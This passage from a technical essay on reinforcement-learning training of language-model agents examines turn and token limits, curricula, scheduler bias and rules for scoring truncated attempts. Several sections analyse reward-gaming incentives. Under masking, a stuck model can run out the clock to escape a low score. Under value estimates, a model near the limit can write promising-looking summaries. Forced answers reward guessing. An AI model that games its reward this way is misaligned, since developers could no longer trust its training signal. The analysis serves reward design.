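Between 25 and 100 steps, the success rate grows by a relative 0.9% or so per step, close to the effect of a discount factor of 0.99. Between 100 and 181 steps, it grows by about 0.05% per step. If every attempt needed 75 more steps of setup, a limit of 100 would leave only 25 for the rest of the work, and success would fall from 34.3% to 17.0%, a relative loss of half. A discount factor of 0.99 would reduce the return by 53%. Under a limit of 175, the same setup would leave 100 steps, and the relative loss would be about 4% at most.

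These figures come from testing Kimi-K2.6 after it was trained, so they reflect its existing pace. A model trained under a tight limit might learn to work faster, which would raise the early part of the curve. The curve also pools easy and hard tasks. Kimi-K2.6 averaged 30.8 steps on the simplest tasks, 48.8 on tasks that combine a few operations, and 77.7 on long workflows. With a limit of 100 steps, an average attempt would have about 69 to spare on the simplest tasks but only 22 on the long workflows. A single limit therefore discourages extra steps most in the long workflows, where preparation is probably most useful.

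One remedy, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier model in the same family, is to limit the number of tokens in each answer according to the type of task. The report explains that longer answers help with complex problems, but outside reasoning tasks the gain often doesn't justify the extra compute. The software cuts off and penalizes any answer that exceeds its budget. According to the report, this made the model much more economical with tokens, but it gives neither the budgets nor the size of the penalty, so the implied discount rate is unknown. This is still a sharp budget, since only answers that exceed it are penalized.

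### Moving the limit during training

Many developers start with a low limit and raise it. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) gives the usual reasons. Short attempts take less compute to generate, so the model gets feedback sooner. Since answers over the limit earn zero, the limit has to rise later if the model is to learn problems that need long reasoning.

DeepScaleR, an open-source project that trained a small model on mathematics, popularised a schedule of 8K tokens followed by 16K. Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, reuse its length-capping reward, which looks for the answer only in the first L tokens of the response y:

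$$
R(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens of } y \text{ contain a correct final answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Lowering the token limit L changes which attempts count as successes. Suppose a group of eight attempts has four correct answers, which take 5K, 7K, 9K and 12K tokens. With L at 16K, the group average is 0.5 and each correct answer gets a weight of +0.5. With L at 8K, only two answers count and the average falls to 0.25. The two short answers now get +0.75, while the two longer correct ones get −0.25, the same as a wrong answer. The update therefore favours short correct answers even though the reward has no length term.

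As Wen and colleagues point out, this depends on the group containing some correct answers within the limit and some over it. If every correct answer exceeds the limit, all eight attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A sudden cut in the limit makes that more likely.

#### Whether the model recovers when the limit rises

In the *AceReason-Nemotron* run, the 8K-token limit at first made a 7-billion-parameter model worse at solving problems, and the model took 1,000 to 2,000 training steps to recover. After the limit rose to 16K, the average answer grew from 4K to about 6.5K tokens within 500 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 55% to 62%, and then length and accuracy levelled off.

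The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* compares a run with a 16K-token limit throughout to one that began at 8K. The staged run reached the same accuracy within roughly 500 steps of the increase in its limit. During the 8K stage, the average answer shrank from about 12.5K tokens to 5.4K, with little change in accuracy on tests that allowed 32K.

The GLM-4.5 report found the opposite. It compared two training runs on a smaller experimental model, one with a limit of 64K tokens throughout and one whose limit rose to 64K in stages. The staged run lost accuracy early and never made up the loss. The report's explanation is that the model had already learned to write answers of up to 64K tokens by imitating examples, and training under shorter limits made it unlearn this. Average length fell, and the final 64K stage didn't restore it.

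The two results may not conflict. Skywork's starting model also wrote long answers, so a habit of writing at length can't fully explain the difference. But Skywork's staged run only had to match a run limited to 16K, and a model that must return to 64K has much more to relearn. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly. *rStar2-Agent* started from a model that had not yet learned long reasoning from examples, so it had less to lose under an 8K limit.

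*Nemotron-Cascade* shows a related problem late in training. Its 24K stage was meant to compress overlong reasoning, and it brought different starting models to an average of around 16K tokens. When the developers tested the finished models with a 64K allowance, the models didn't use all of it, so the developers added a 40K stage to encourage longer reasoning. A training limit can therefore affect how long a model works even after the limit is removed. The GLM-4.5 result is more worrying for slow preparation, because raising the limit later may not restore a habit that an early limit removed.

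#### When to raise it

Two of the runs used the share of truncated attempts to decide when to raise their limits. *rStar2-Agent* raised its limit from 8K to 12K after 300 steps, when the share had settled at around 10% and rewards had stopped rising. *AgentMath* raised its limits when more than 10% of attempts were truncated.

If the lengths of successful attempts are normally distributed and 10% of them would overrun, the implied discount rate at the limit is about 0.195 divided by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 15 turns, one more turn lowers the expected reward by 1.3%, slightly more than the 1% under a discount factor of 0.99. At a truncated share of 1%, the reduction is under 0.2%. So a developer who waits until 10% of attempts are truncated before raising the limit lets each extra turn lower the expected reward about as much as an ordinary discount would. The true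 reduction is probably somewhat smaller, because failures make up a disproportionate share of the truncated attempts.

#### Tightening and loosening in turn

Wen and colleagues moved the limit in both directions. Their limit followed a cosine curve over 640 training steps, starting at 16,384 tokens, falling to 8,192 at step 320 and returning to 16,384 at step 640:

$$
L(t)=12{,}288+4{,}096\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{640}\right)
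$$

They ran three such cycles on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares its accuracy and average answer length on the 2024 AIME with those of a baseline that used DeepScaleR's two stages.

| Point in training | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.2% | 12,333 |
| First compressed model | 33.3% | 8,065 |
| Second compressed model | 38.1% | 7,266 |
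| Third compressed model | 40.4% | 7,093 |
| Third expanded model | 43.6% | 10,049 |
| Two-stage baseline (8K, then 16K) | 42.8% | 10,453 |

Accuracy rose in each cycle while the compressed answers got shorter. The advantage over the two-stage baseline is small, at 0.8 points on this test and 1.3 points on the 2025 AIME. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method was half a point behind on the 2024 test and 4.6 points ahead on the 2025 one. The compressed model shows a clearer gain, coming within 2.4 points of the baseline while using about a third fewer tokens.

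Tightening the limit caused sharp drops in accuracy in the faster cycles of 320 and 480 steps, but only a mild drop in the 640-step cycle. Answer lengths reached their highest and lowest points 100 to 200 steps after the limit did, so a developer who checks lengths just after a change will underestimate its effect.

Wen and colleagues also counted words that mark different kinds of reasoning. The word "wait", which usually introduces a check or a change of mind, became rarer as the limit tightened and more common as it loosened. Words that mark ordinary deduction, such as "so", barely changed. Word counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that a tight limit falls mostly on checking, which is the step in a mathematics answer that most resembles an agent's slow preparation. (Kimi K2.5's Toggle method also switches between training with and without a token budget.)

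### Limits that nobody sets on purpose

An environment may stop any single command after, say, ten minutes. An agent then couldn't run the 20-minute test suite in the first table as one command, however much of the two hours remained. It could still run the tests in smaller pieces, but a developer who looked only at the two-hour limit would think the agent had plenty of time to run the suite.

The training system can also impose a limit, because each update needs a batch of finished attempts and a few attempts take far longer than the rest. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) surveys ways to generate attempts faster and examines whether updates still follow the intended objective with each method.

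#### Cancelling the slowest attempts

The scheduler that Yang and colleagues used to train T1 starts more attempts than it needs, accepts the first ones to finish and cancels the rest. They acknowledge that this can favour faster tasks. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts, or about 9%, but a minority of long tasks could lose a much larger share of its attempts. If 56 of the 561 attempts came from long tasks and included all 48 that were cancelled, only 8 of the 513 accepted attempts would come from long tasks, reducing their share from 10% to 1.6%.

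Cancelling an attempt differs from scoring it zero if the update leaves the attempt out. The model isn't penalized for being slow, but an attempt that would have succeeded can't be reinforced either. If the scheduler keeps only half of the attempts that use a slow method, that method's successes and failures have half as much effect on training. The cutoff also depends on how quickly the other attempts finish, so no fixed number of turns or seconds guarantees that an attempt will be kept.

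*TAILROLL* (2026) ends a slow attempt only when enough others at the same task have finished, and caps how often it does so. In a test on problems from AMC12, an American school mathematics competition, caps of 2% and 5% led to slightly higher final rewards than no termination. Ending attempts more aggressively was associated with lower reward, possibly because the model could still have learned from the attempts it lost. The test lasted 40 training steps with one random seed, so it can't show whether small caps are harmless over a long run.

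The training system for *Kimi K2* pauses long unfinished attempts instead of cancelling them and resumes them in the next round of training, so the work isn't lost.

#### Asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, the model generates new attempts while updates go on, so updates don't wait for the slowest attempt, but short attempts still arrive first. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short attempts dominate the earliest batches. It describes limiting how many attempts from each dataset run at once and discarding some of the short attempts that come back early. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that generates several batches' worth of attempts before the first update and then builds each batch from attempts of every length, to reduce the risk that the model learns a false association between length and reward.

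A second bias comes from the age of attempts. A long attempt may begin under one version of the model and end several updates later. Developers call this gap staleness, and some systems discard attempts that are too stale. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide staleness into what builds up while the model is writing and what builds up while the finished attempt waits to be used in training.

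For example, a short attempt written entirely under version 15 and used at version 18 has a staleness of 3. A long attempt might begin under version 10, finish under version 16 and also be used at version 18. If its tokens are spread evenly over versions 10 to 16, their average age is 3 updates when the attempt finishes and 5 when it is used. A rule that discards anything with a staleness above 4 would remove the long attempt, even though it waited only two updates to be used and the short one waited three.

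Li and colleagues found that problems the model solved less often tended to have staler attempts, so filtering by age also removes more of the hard problems. Their own filter gives writing time less weight if the current model would still have written much the same text. At equal clock time, their full method, which also controls the waiting queue, improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 18.7% over asynchronous training without a filter. That result doesn't show how much the fairer treatment of long attempts contributed.

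*VenusRL* (2026) argues that its scheduler, which runs easy-to-finish work first, can't hold up long attempts forever. Generation can run only a bounded number of updates ahead of training, so only a bounded number of short attempts can overtake a long one. As the long attempt approaches the maximum age, the scheduler moves it to the front. This argument is sound for attempts that a system only delays, but it doesn't apply to those that a system cancels, or discards once they are too old.

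A developer can test for this kind of bias by training again with the same number of attempts discarded at random, a control the rollout survey recommends for methods that select attempts. If the model then behaves differently, for instance by taking longer or preparing more, the original rule affected more than the speed of training.

### Measuring what a limit costs

The following procedure estimates the cost of extra steps for any of the four units.

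1. Run a batch of attempts with a limit several times looser than the planned one. Record the length of each attempt in every unit, the type of task and whether the attempt succeeded.
2. Plot the lengths of the successful attempts, separately for each type of task, and mark the planned limit.
3. Find the share of successes that lie beyond the limit. These are the successes that truncation would remove.
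4. Count the successes that finished in the last few units before the limit. Divide by the number of units, and then by the number of all successes within the limit. The result is the implied discount rate for the first extra unit.
5. For a setup step that adds k units, divide the number of successes within B − k by the number within B. The result is the fraction of expected reward that would survive.

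If 860 of a batch's 900 successes finished within the planned limit of 100 turns, the limit would truncate the other 40, or 4.4%. If 43 finished between turns 91 and 100, or 4.3 per turn, dividing by 860 gives an implied rate of 0.5% per turn. If 740 finished within 80 turns, a setup step of 20 turns would keep 86% of the expected reward, so it would have to raise the success rate by about 16% (from 50% to 58%, for example) to be worth doing. Under a discount of 0.99 per turn, the required increase would be about 22%.

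The share of attempts that reach a limit changes during training as the attempts get longer or shorter. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports how many questions a medical web-search agent finished within its tool-call and context limits. Training raised that share from 67.6% to 72.5% on one benchmark and from 58.0% to 63.5% on another, while answers got shorter and rewards rose. Even after training, more than a quarter of questions on the first benchmark and more than a third on the second reached a limit. A developer should therefore repeat the measurement every few hundred steps and include attempts that the scheduler cancelled, which may not appear in a log of finished ones.

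## Deciding what a truncated attempt is worth

Even a carefully measured limit cuts off some attempts, which the training software must then score or leave out. The calculations so far assume that a truncated attempt earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. Under other rules, the same limit can penalize a slow attempt twice as much or hardly at all.

### How strongly each rule pushes a model to finish

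Let f be the share of attempts at a task that finish within the limit, and q the success rate among the attempts that finish. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If a truncated attempt counts for v, the expected reward is

$$
J = f\,q + (1-f)\,v
$$

A small increase in f raises J by q − v times that increase, so q − v is the weight that training puts on finishing, as distinct from getting answers right. If a truncated attempt earns zero, this weight is q. If the software also deducts a penalty c, then v = −c and the weight is q + c.

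Masking a truncated attempt, which leaves it out of the update, has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the group baseline b, because the update weights each attempt's tokens by its reward minus b. The weight on finishing is then q − b. If the software computes b by averaging only the finished attempts, b equals q and the weight is zero. If it averages all attempts and counts the truncated ones as zero, b is fq and the weight is q(1 − f).

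The table shows this calculation for a group of ten attempts. Eight finish and four of those are right, so f = 0.8 and q = 0.5.

| Rule for truncated attempts | Group baseline | Right answer | Wrong answer | Truncated attempt | Weight on finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a wrong answer | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.5 |
| Extra penalty of 0.5 | 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.80 | 1.0 |
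| Masked, baseline over all attempts | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Masked, baseline over finished attempts | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the average weight of the eight finished attempts minus the weight of a truncated one. Masking removes most or all of the pressure to finish in time. With a baseline over all attempts, the remaining pressure falls as truncation becomes rarer. At q = 0.5, it is 0.4 when 20% of attempts finish and 0.025 when 95% do.

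### Counting it as a wrong answer

Scoring truncated attempts as zero needs no extra machinery, and it suits a model that will work under the same limit after training.

A training run described in *PAEC* (2026) capped each answer at 3,072 tokens to save computing power. About a tenth of answers hit the cap early in training, and the share fell as training went on. *PAEC* describes the cap as a selection pressure against long answers and acknowledges that models which rely on longer reasoning might benefit from more room. The fall in truncated answers is hard to interpret because it would look the same whether the model had cut waste or stopped doing slow but useful work.

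*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the training method of that name, argues that this rule can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. The paper calls this reward noise. The objection holds only when the limit exists to keep training within the available compute. In that case, the score is wrong for every truncated attempt that would have succeeded if allowed to continue.

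The weight q also makes the pressure depend on difficulty. It is 0.9 on a task where 90% of the model's finished attempts succeed, and 0.05 where 5% do. If no attempt succeeds, the update is zero, so the model isn't trained to stop even when it repeats the same sentence until the limit.

### Adding a penalty

An extra penalty gives that signal, because the weight on finishing is still c when q is zero. But it also makes handing in even a poor answer more attractive than continuing.

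Suppose a coding agent near its turn limit has an untested fix with a 30% chance of being right. Testing and repairing it would raise that to 60%, but the agent has only a 60% chance of finishing in time. A correct fix scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If running out of turns also scores 0, testing is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and submitting now is worth 0.30, so the agent should test. If running out of turns instead carries a penalty of 0.5, testing is worth 0.36 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, so the agent should submit the untested fix. The same is true for any penalty above 0.15.

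The penalty also has the largest proportional effect on hard tasks. When a setup turn pushes some attempts past the limit, the expected reward lost is (q + c)/q times what it would be if truncated attempts scored zero. With c = 0.5, the loss is twice as large at q = 0.5 and six times as large at q = 0.1. The penalty would therefore discourage preparation most on hard tasks, even if the developer wants agents to prepare more on them.

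Changing the reward scale can turn a penalty into a bonus by accident. DAPO scores right answers +1 and wrong ones −1. On that scale, a truncated attempt with a score of 0 does better than a wrong answer, and the weight on finishing becomes 2q − 1. This is negative whenever fewer than half of the finished attempts succeed, so training would push the model to run out the clock on its harder tasks. (DAPO's own soft penalty starts before the limit and grows with length.)

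### Masking

DAPO first addressed reward noise by leaving truncated attempts out of the update, which it calls overlong filtering. The experiments trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. Plain GRPO reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, and adding filtering raised this to 36%, or about two more of the 30 problems. The complete method reached 50%.

The table that reports these scores adds one technique at a time, so the six points measure the effect of adding filtering to plain GRPO and may not carry over to the complete method. The complete method may not have used filtering. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, the open-source training library on which the DAPO team built its system, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering because it overlapped with the soft penalty.

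In the blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze disputes that masking and a length penalty overlap at all. A length penalty makes the update favour short correct answers over long ones, whereas "[m]asking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." By the algebra above, the claim about masking is exactly true when the baseline covers only finished attempts. kalomaze also objects that DAPO's baseline includes the truncated attempts that the loss then leaves out. This inconsistency is also the source of the remaining pressure of q(1 − f).

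#### The effect on setup steps

In the earlier example, 30 turns of setup raised the success rate from 60% to 63% but lowered the share of attempts that fit under the limit from 99.6% to 74.8%, so scoring truncated attempts zero discourages setup. Suppose instead that the software masks truncated attempts, so the quarter of setup attempts that ran out of time have no effect on the update. If half the attempts in a group do the setup, the baseline over finished attempts is about 0.61. Finished attempts with setup score slightly above the baseline on average and those without score slightly below, so the update makes setup more likely.

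With this baseline, masking reinforces any setup that raises the success rate among finished attempts, no matter how many attempts it pushes past the limit. With a baseline over all attempts, masking favors setup only very slightly here. Masking is therefore closer to having no limit than to having a sharp budget, at least as far as the reward is concerned.

#### Escaping a bad score

Masking also has opposite effects on attempts that are likely to succeed and attempts that are likely to fail. With a baseline of 0.4, a wrong answer gets a weight of −0.4 and a truncated attempt gets 0. An attempt with an 80% chance of being right has an expected weight of +0.4 if it finishes, so training encourages it to finish. An attempt with a 20% chance has an expected weight of −0.2 if it finishes and 0 if it runs to the limit, so training encourages it to run on. The average pressure in the table combines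 these two effects. A model that can tell when it is stuck could learn to run to the limit instead of giving an answer that is probably wrong.

Experiments with code-writing models support the prediction that masking makes answers longer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, varied the share of truncated attempts that they masked. The more they masked, the faster answers grew and the closer to the limit their length settled. When they masked every truncated attempt, accuracy rose quickly at first but then dropped.

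The preferred rule masks a truncated attempt only if it contains no incorrect answer and hasn't fallen into repetition, which the software checks by comparing the attempt's last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. Even then, the software masks it only with a set probability. This gave higher final accuracy than masking all truncated attempts or none.

Li and colleagues use a baseline over all attempts, so masking 30% of truncated attempts should leave a weight on finishing of q(1 − 0.3f). At f = 0.8 and q = 0.5 that is 0.38, about three quarters of the weight without masking. But answers grew about as fast as with complete masking, so something else must also have been lengthening them. One candidate is that Li and colleagues loosened two constraints on how far each update can move the model, which they found also lengthened answers.

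#### When masking helps

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared masking truncated attempts with giving them a negative reward while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Masking was clearly better at limits of 8K and 16K tokens, but its advantage shrank at 24K, and at 32K masking could make the model worse. They recommend masking at first and switching to a penalty late in training, when the limit is high.

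The likely explanation is that different limits truncate different kinds of attempts. A limit of 8K cuts off a lot of sound reasoning, and penalizing it teaches the model to reason less. Few sound attempts reach 32K, and the attempts that do get that far are often stuck. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, found that answers truncated at 20K tokens were also often repetitive or never-ending. It concluded that masking at such limits does little harm because it mainly removes unproductive attempts. The results at 32K suggest that masking does do harm, since it spares the attempts that most deserve a penalty. *Part I* also found that models trained with masking at 20K tended to write longer answers than models trained without it.

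kalomaze's larger worry is that a user of the finished model can't mask anything. The training reward then describes only the attempts that fit, while users also get the ones that don't. Since hard problems need longer attempts, masking may gradually remove them from training. The blog post's example is Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. Its developers called filtering essential for stability, but then found that rewards went up while scores on separate tests went down. They traced the problem to small batches and reported that larger ones fixed it. kalomaze suspects masking, but concedes that the runs have too many confounding factors to prove it.

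#### What the training libraries do

The main open-source libraries mostly leave masking off. In Hugging Face's TRL library, masking is off by default, according to the *GRPO Trainer* documentation. The default limit is 256 tokens per answer. A developer who keeps both defaults and uses a correctness reward will score nearly every longer answer as a failure.

When a developer turns masking on, the source code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* still computes the group average over all attempts, including truncated ones. With a reward of zero for truncated attempts, the weight on finishing is q(1 − f). Two other details of the code matter:

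- The default loss divides the update by the number of tokens in all attempts, including masked ones. If eight attempts finish at 4,000 tokens each and two run to a limit of 16,000, half of the 64,000 tokens belong to masked attempts, and the update is half as large as it would be if the software counted only the finished attempts.
- The code treats an attempt as truncated if its last token isn't an end marker or padding. An agent that reaches a turn limit just after completing a tool call would probably count as finished, so masking wouldn't apply to it.

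rLLM, a library for training agents, also leaves its overlong filter off by default, with a limit of 20 steps per attempt and no time limit. verl's DAPO recipe doesn't implement filtering. Swift, another training library, is the exception, because the settings it suggests in Swift's *DAPO* guide turn the filter on together with the soft penalty.

A developer can find out which baseline a library uses by testing it on the group of ten attempts from the table. With scaling by the spread of rewards turned off, a right answer should get a weight of +0.6 if the library averages all attempts and +0.5 if it averages only the finished ones.

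### Grading the work as it stands

A truncated mathematics attempt usually has no final answer to check, but a truncated coding agent leaves files behind, and a program can run the tests on them whether or not the agent said it was done. In that case v is the pass rate of truncated attempts. If 30% of them pass, the weight on finishing in the running example falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

This rule rewards an agent for getting a working version early and improving it afterwards, which is good practice when time is uncertain. It also makes setup less risky, because an attempt that spends 30 turns on preparation and reaches the limit during its final checks can still earn full reward.

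The Agentica project and the company Together AI decided against rewarding truncated attempts, even those with a correct fix, when they trained the coding agent DeepSWE in 2025. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 4,500 software tasks, with a reward of 1 if the agent's fix passed a selection of tests and 0 otherwise. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) explains that an agent may stumble on a correct fix without knowing it. For example, it might fix the bug in its first ten steps and then edit unrelated files until it reaches the limit. Rewarding that attempt would reinforce the later edits as much as the fix, and according to the post, such habits accumulate until the reward collapses.

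Their software masks every attempt that reaches the maximum context, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout, even if its fix would pass. They call this compact filtering. An agent can then earn a reward only by deliberately submitting its work, which they hope will encourage it to test more thoroughly first.

In a comparison of training with and without the filter on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Together AI also credits the filter with shifting effort from long thinking in each step to more steps. The evidence is a graph from one run with the filter on, in which the average response got shorter while the number of steps per attempt rose. The graph has no matching run without the filter, so the shift could have come from the training itself. It is consistent with the algebra, though, since masking attempts that reach the step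 limit means extra steps carry little penalty.

Masking all three limits also treats different causes alike. A busy machine can push an attempt past 20 minutes, and penalizing the model for that would only add noise. The agent has much more control over how many steps it takes. A developer could therefore mask timeouts but score attempts that reach the step limit as failures, which would still discourage the agent from taking too many steps without penalizing it for a slow machine. DeepSWE's training kept one hard time limit, scoring a fix zero if its tests took longer than five minutes, whereas the official benchmark allows 30 minutes.

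Partial credit for truncated attempts would be a compromise. If tests pass on 30% of truncated attempts and each pass earns half the normal reward, v is 0.15 and the weight on finishing is 0.35. Agents would still gain by submitting, and truncated attempts that had found a fix would receive some reinforcement.

### Forcing a final answer

The software can also stop the agent from acting and make it answer using the information it has. *AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that answer questions about detailed images by zooming in on parts of them over several turns.

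They criticise two earlier systems of the same kind. DeepEyes treats attempts that exceed the budget as wrong, which they argue discourages long searches and ties the agent to its training budget. Mini-o3 masks those attempts, so the agent learns nothing about what to do when time runs out. As evidence, they report that Mini-o3's accuracy on the hard questions of VisualProbe, a visual search benchmark, falls from 48.0% with 32 turns to 26.5% with 4. With only 4 turns, it often asks for another look at the image and never answers.

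In AdaTurn, the prompt states the turn limit, which varies between 4 and 12 during training. If the agent asks for a tool on its last turn, the software goes back to the point before that request and adds a message saying that the tool budget is used up and the agent must give its best answer. It then scores that answer like any other and trains on the whole attempt.

| Accuracy | Mini-o3, 4 turns | AdaTurn, 4 turns | Mini-o3, 32 turns | AdaTurn, 32 turns |
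|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProbe, hard | 26.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% | 48.1% |
| VisualProbe, medium | 36.7% | 47.6% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| VisualProbe, easy | 42.4% | 61.2% | 67.0% | 66.7% |

The gains at 4 turns are large, and the two agents are about equal at 32. Liang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to training on the forced answer. They tested this by comparing versions of AdaTurn, such as training only on the final turn or leaving the earlier turns out of the update. Both did worse than training on the whole attempt, which suggests that agents have to learn how to search within a budget as well as how to answer at the end. But every version kept the forced answer, so the tests don't separate its effect from that of stating and varying the budget.

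Now v is the success rate of forced answers. If they are right 30% of the time, the weight on finishing is 0.2, the same as when tests pass on 30% of unfinished work. But here training can improve the forced answers, and as they approach the quality of voluntary ones, the loss from reaching the limit shrinks to zero. An agent that relies on this could fail in a setting where no final message prompts it to answer. Forcing answers also rewards guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so v can't easily fall below 0.25.

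Training on overlong attempts can also make a model reason for longer. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to teach a model to stop reasoning at 20,000 tokens. The developers cut reasoning off at that length, inserted the marker that ends it, and trained the model to imitate the resulting 10,709 examples. They report that the model's reasoning got longer instead. They tentatively suggest that some phrases, such as "Alternatively", lead to longer reasoning, and that choosing only long examples taught the model to use them more often. They also tried computing the loss only on the marker.

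This result comes from imitation training, which reinforces every token in its examples, so it applies only loosely to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the long reasoning before a forced answer becomes less likely if the answer is wrong and more likely if it is right. A right answer therefore also reinforces whatever habits made the attempt run over.

### Estimating the value of continuing

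In a method that estimates value, such as PPO, a truncated attempt could instead receive the estimated value of the point where it stopped, as in the Hopper experiments. Zehnder (2026), whose paper *rl-triton* describes a library that speeds up these calculations, points out that the developer has to supply this estimate because the next value in memory belongs to the start of a different attempt.

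For example, suppose the estimated chance of success was 40% just before the final step and 45% after it, with no discount. If the software treats the cutoff as a truncation, the final step gets a credit of 0.05. If it treats the cutoff as a natural end, the final step gets −0.40, although the agent did nothing wrong.

If truncated attempts have an average estimate of 0.4, the weight on finishing is 0.1. That removes most of the penalty that the limit imposes, provided the estimates are right. If the estimator overrates long, unfinished attempts so that v exceeds q, training will push the model to overrun. Near the limit, a model could also learn to write text that looks promising, such as a confident summary of progress. Letting some truncated attempts run on would give a true success rate for checking the estimates, but would use some of the computing power that the limit was meant to save.

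### Dividing the loss by length

GRPO divides each attempt's loss by its length, which works against the pressure to finish. In the earlier group of ten, with a baseline of 0.4 and truncated attempts scored as zero, a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a weight of −0.4 spread over its length, or −0.0001 per token. A truncated attempt of 16,000 tokens gets −0.000025 per token. A failing attempt is therefore penalized only a quarter as much per token if it runs to the limit. The Dr. GRPO paper identified this length bias, which can make failed answers longer.

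Dividing each attempt by its own length weakens the overall pressure to finish but doesn't reverse it. With finished attempts at 4,000 tokens and truncated ones at 16,000, finished attempts average +0.000025 per token and truncated ones −0.000025, a difference of 0.00005. Dividing every attempt by the average length of 6,400 tokens instead gives a difference of 0.000078, so dividing by each attempt's own length removes about a third of the pressure in this example. It does the most damage on tasks the model rarely solves, where there are few right answers to reinforce and long failures get the smallest penalty per token.

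DAPO's developers also found that GRPO's division by answer length kept the update from effectively penalizing the gibberish and repeated words that very long answers often contained, and that answer length then grew unhealthily. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has the same divisor. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the Dr. GRPO paper showed that this reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the divisor still depends on length. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, and DeepSWE's training did the same.

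TRL now uses DAPO's version by default and advises against the original GRPO loss. If truncated attempts keep becoming more common even though they score zero, a developer should check which of these formulas the software uses before lowering the limit or adding a penalty, since either change would also discourage slow steps more strongly in attempts that succeed.

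## Penalising length gradually: DAPO's soft penalty and its alternatives

The rules for truncated attempts all take effect at the limit. A developer can also start lowering the reward earlier, so that a long attempt loses a little of its reward instead of all of it.

### DAPO's soft overlong punishment

The best-known penalty of this kind is DAPO's soft overlong punishment, which adds a second term to the score for correctness. For an answer y of |y| tokens, the term is

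$$
R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1 & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}
$$

Here L_max is the longest allowed answer and L_cache is the width of a window just below it. *DAPO* used a 4,096-token window starting at 16,384 tokens. Generation stopped at L_max, which was 20,480 tokens, so the last line of the formula never applied.

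Added to DAPO's score of +1 or −1, the term gives these totals:

| Answer length (tokens) | Length term | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Right and wrong answers of the same length differ by 2 points, and an answer that uses the whole window loses 1 point, half that gap. A right answer that fills the window therefore scores higher than any wrong one. A truncated attempt usually has no final answer and scores −2. On a scale where a wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores 1 before any length penalty, this becomes −0.5, which matches the extra penalty of 0.5 in the earlier comparison of truncation rules.

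The penalty depends only on total length, so it doesn't matter where in the answer a setup step appears. A 1,000-token plan incurs no penalty if the answer still ends by token 16,384. If the answer would take 17,000 tokens without the plan, adding the plan lowers the reward by 1,000/4,096, or 0.24 points, so it has to raise the chance of success by 12 percentage points to be worth writing.

When the length is uncertain, the expected penalty for one more token is the share of answers that end inside the 4,096-token penalty window, divided by 4,096. If 10% of answers end there, 100 extra tokens lower the expected reward by about 0.0024 points, which a rise of 0.12 percentage points in the success rate would offset. The cap at 20,480 tokens lowers the expected reward further. On average, the soft penalty equals a 1-point deduction for passing a hidden threshold drawn uniformly at random from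 the window.

*FLOORA* (2026), which describes a model that designs floor plans, uses the same formula and notes that it "does not incentivize shorter completions" in general. The settings are easy to get wrong. The open-source version documented in AgentScope's `trinity.common.rewards.dapo_reward` module takes a maximum length, a window length and a penalty factor. If the code follows the formula, setting the maximum to 16,384 and the window to 4,096 will start the penalty at 12,288.

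In the *DAPO* experiments, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38% to 41% when the team added the soft penalty, a gain of about one problem in 30. Like the gain from overlong filtering, this comes from a cumulative comparison. The team added the penalty to a method that already included filtering and a looser bound on how much one update can raise a token's probability, and no run removes the penalty from the finished method.

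*RetroAgent* (2026) uses a similarly shaped penalty for an agent that plans how to make a molecule from chemicals a laboratory can buy. The first 20 calls to a chemistry model carry no penalty. Each further call lowers the reward by 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.3. If a success is worth 1, a setup call in an attempt that ends at call 25 has to add 2 percentage points to the chance of success to be worthwhile. The penalty reaches its maximum at call 35, so calls after that don't lower the reward further.

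### LASER: a bonus for finishing under a target

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, share DAPO's objection to punishing sound answers for being long. Their method, LASER, leaves room for long answers and pays a bonus for short correct ones:

$$
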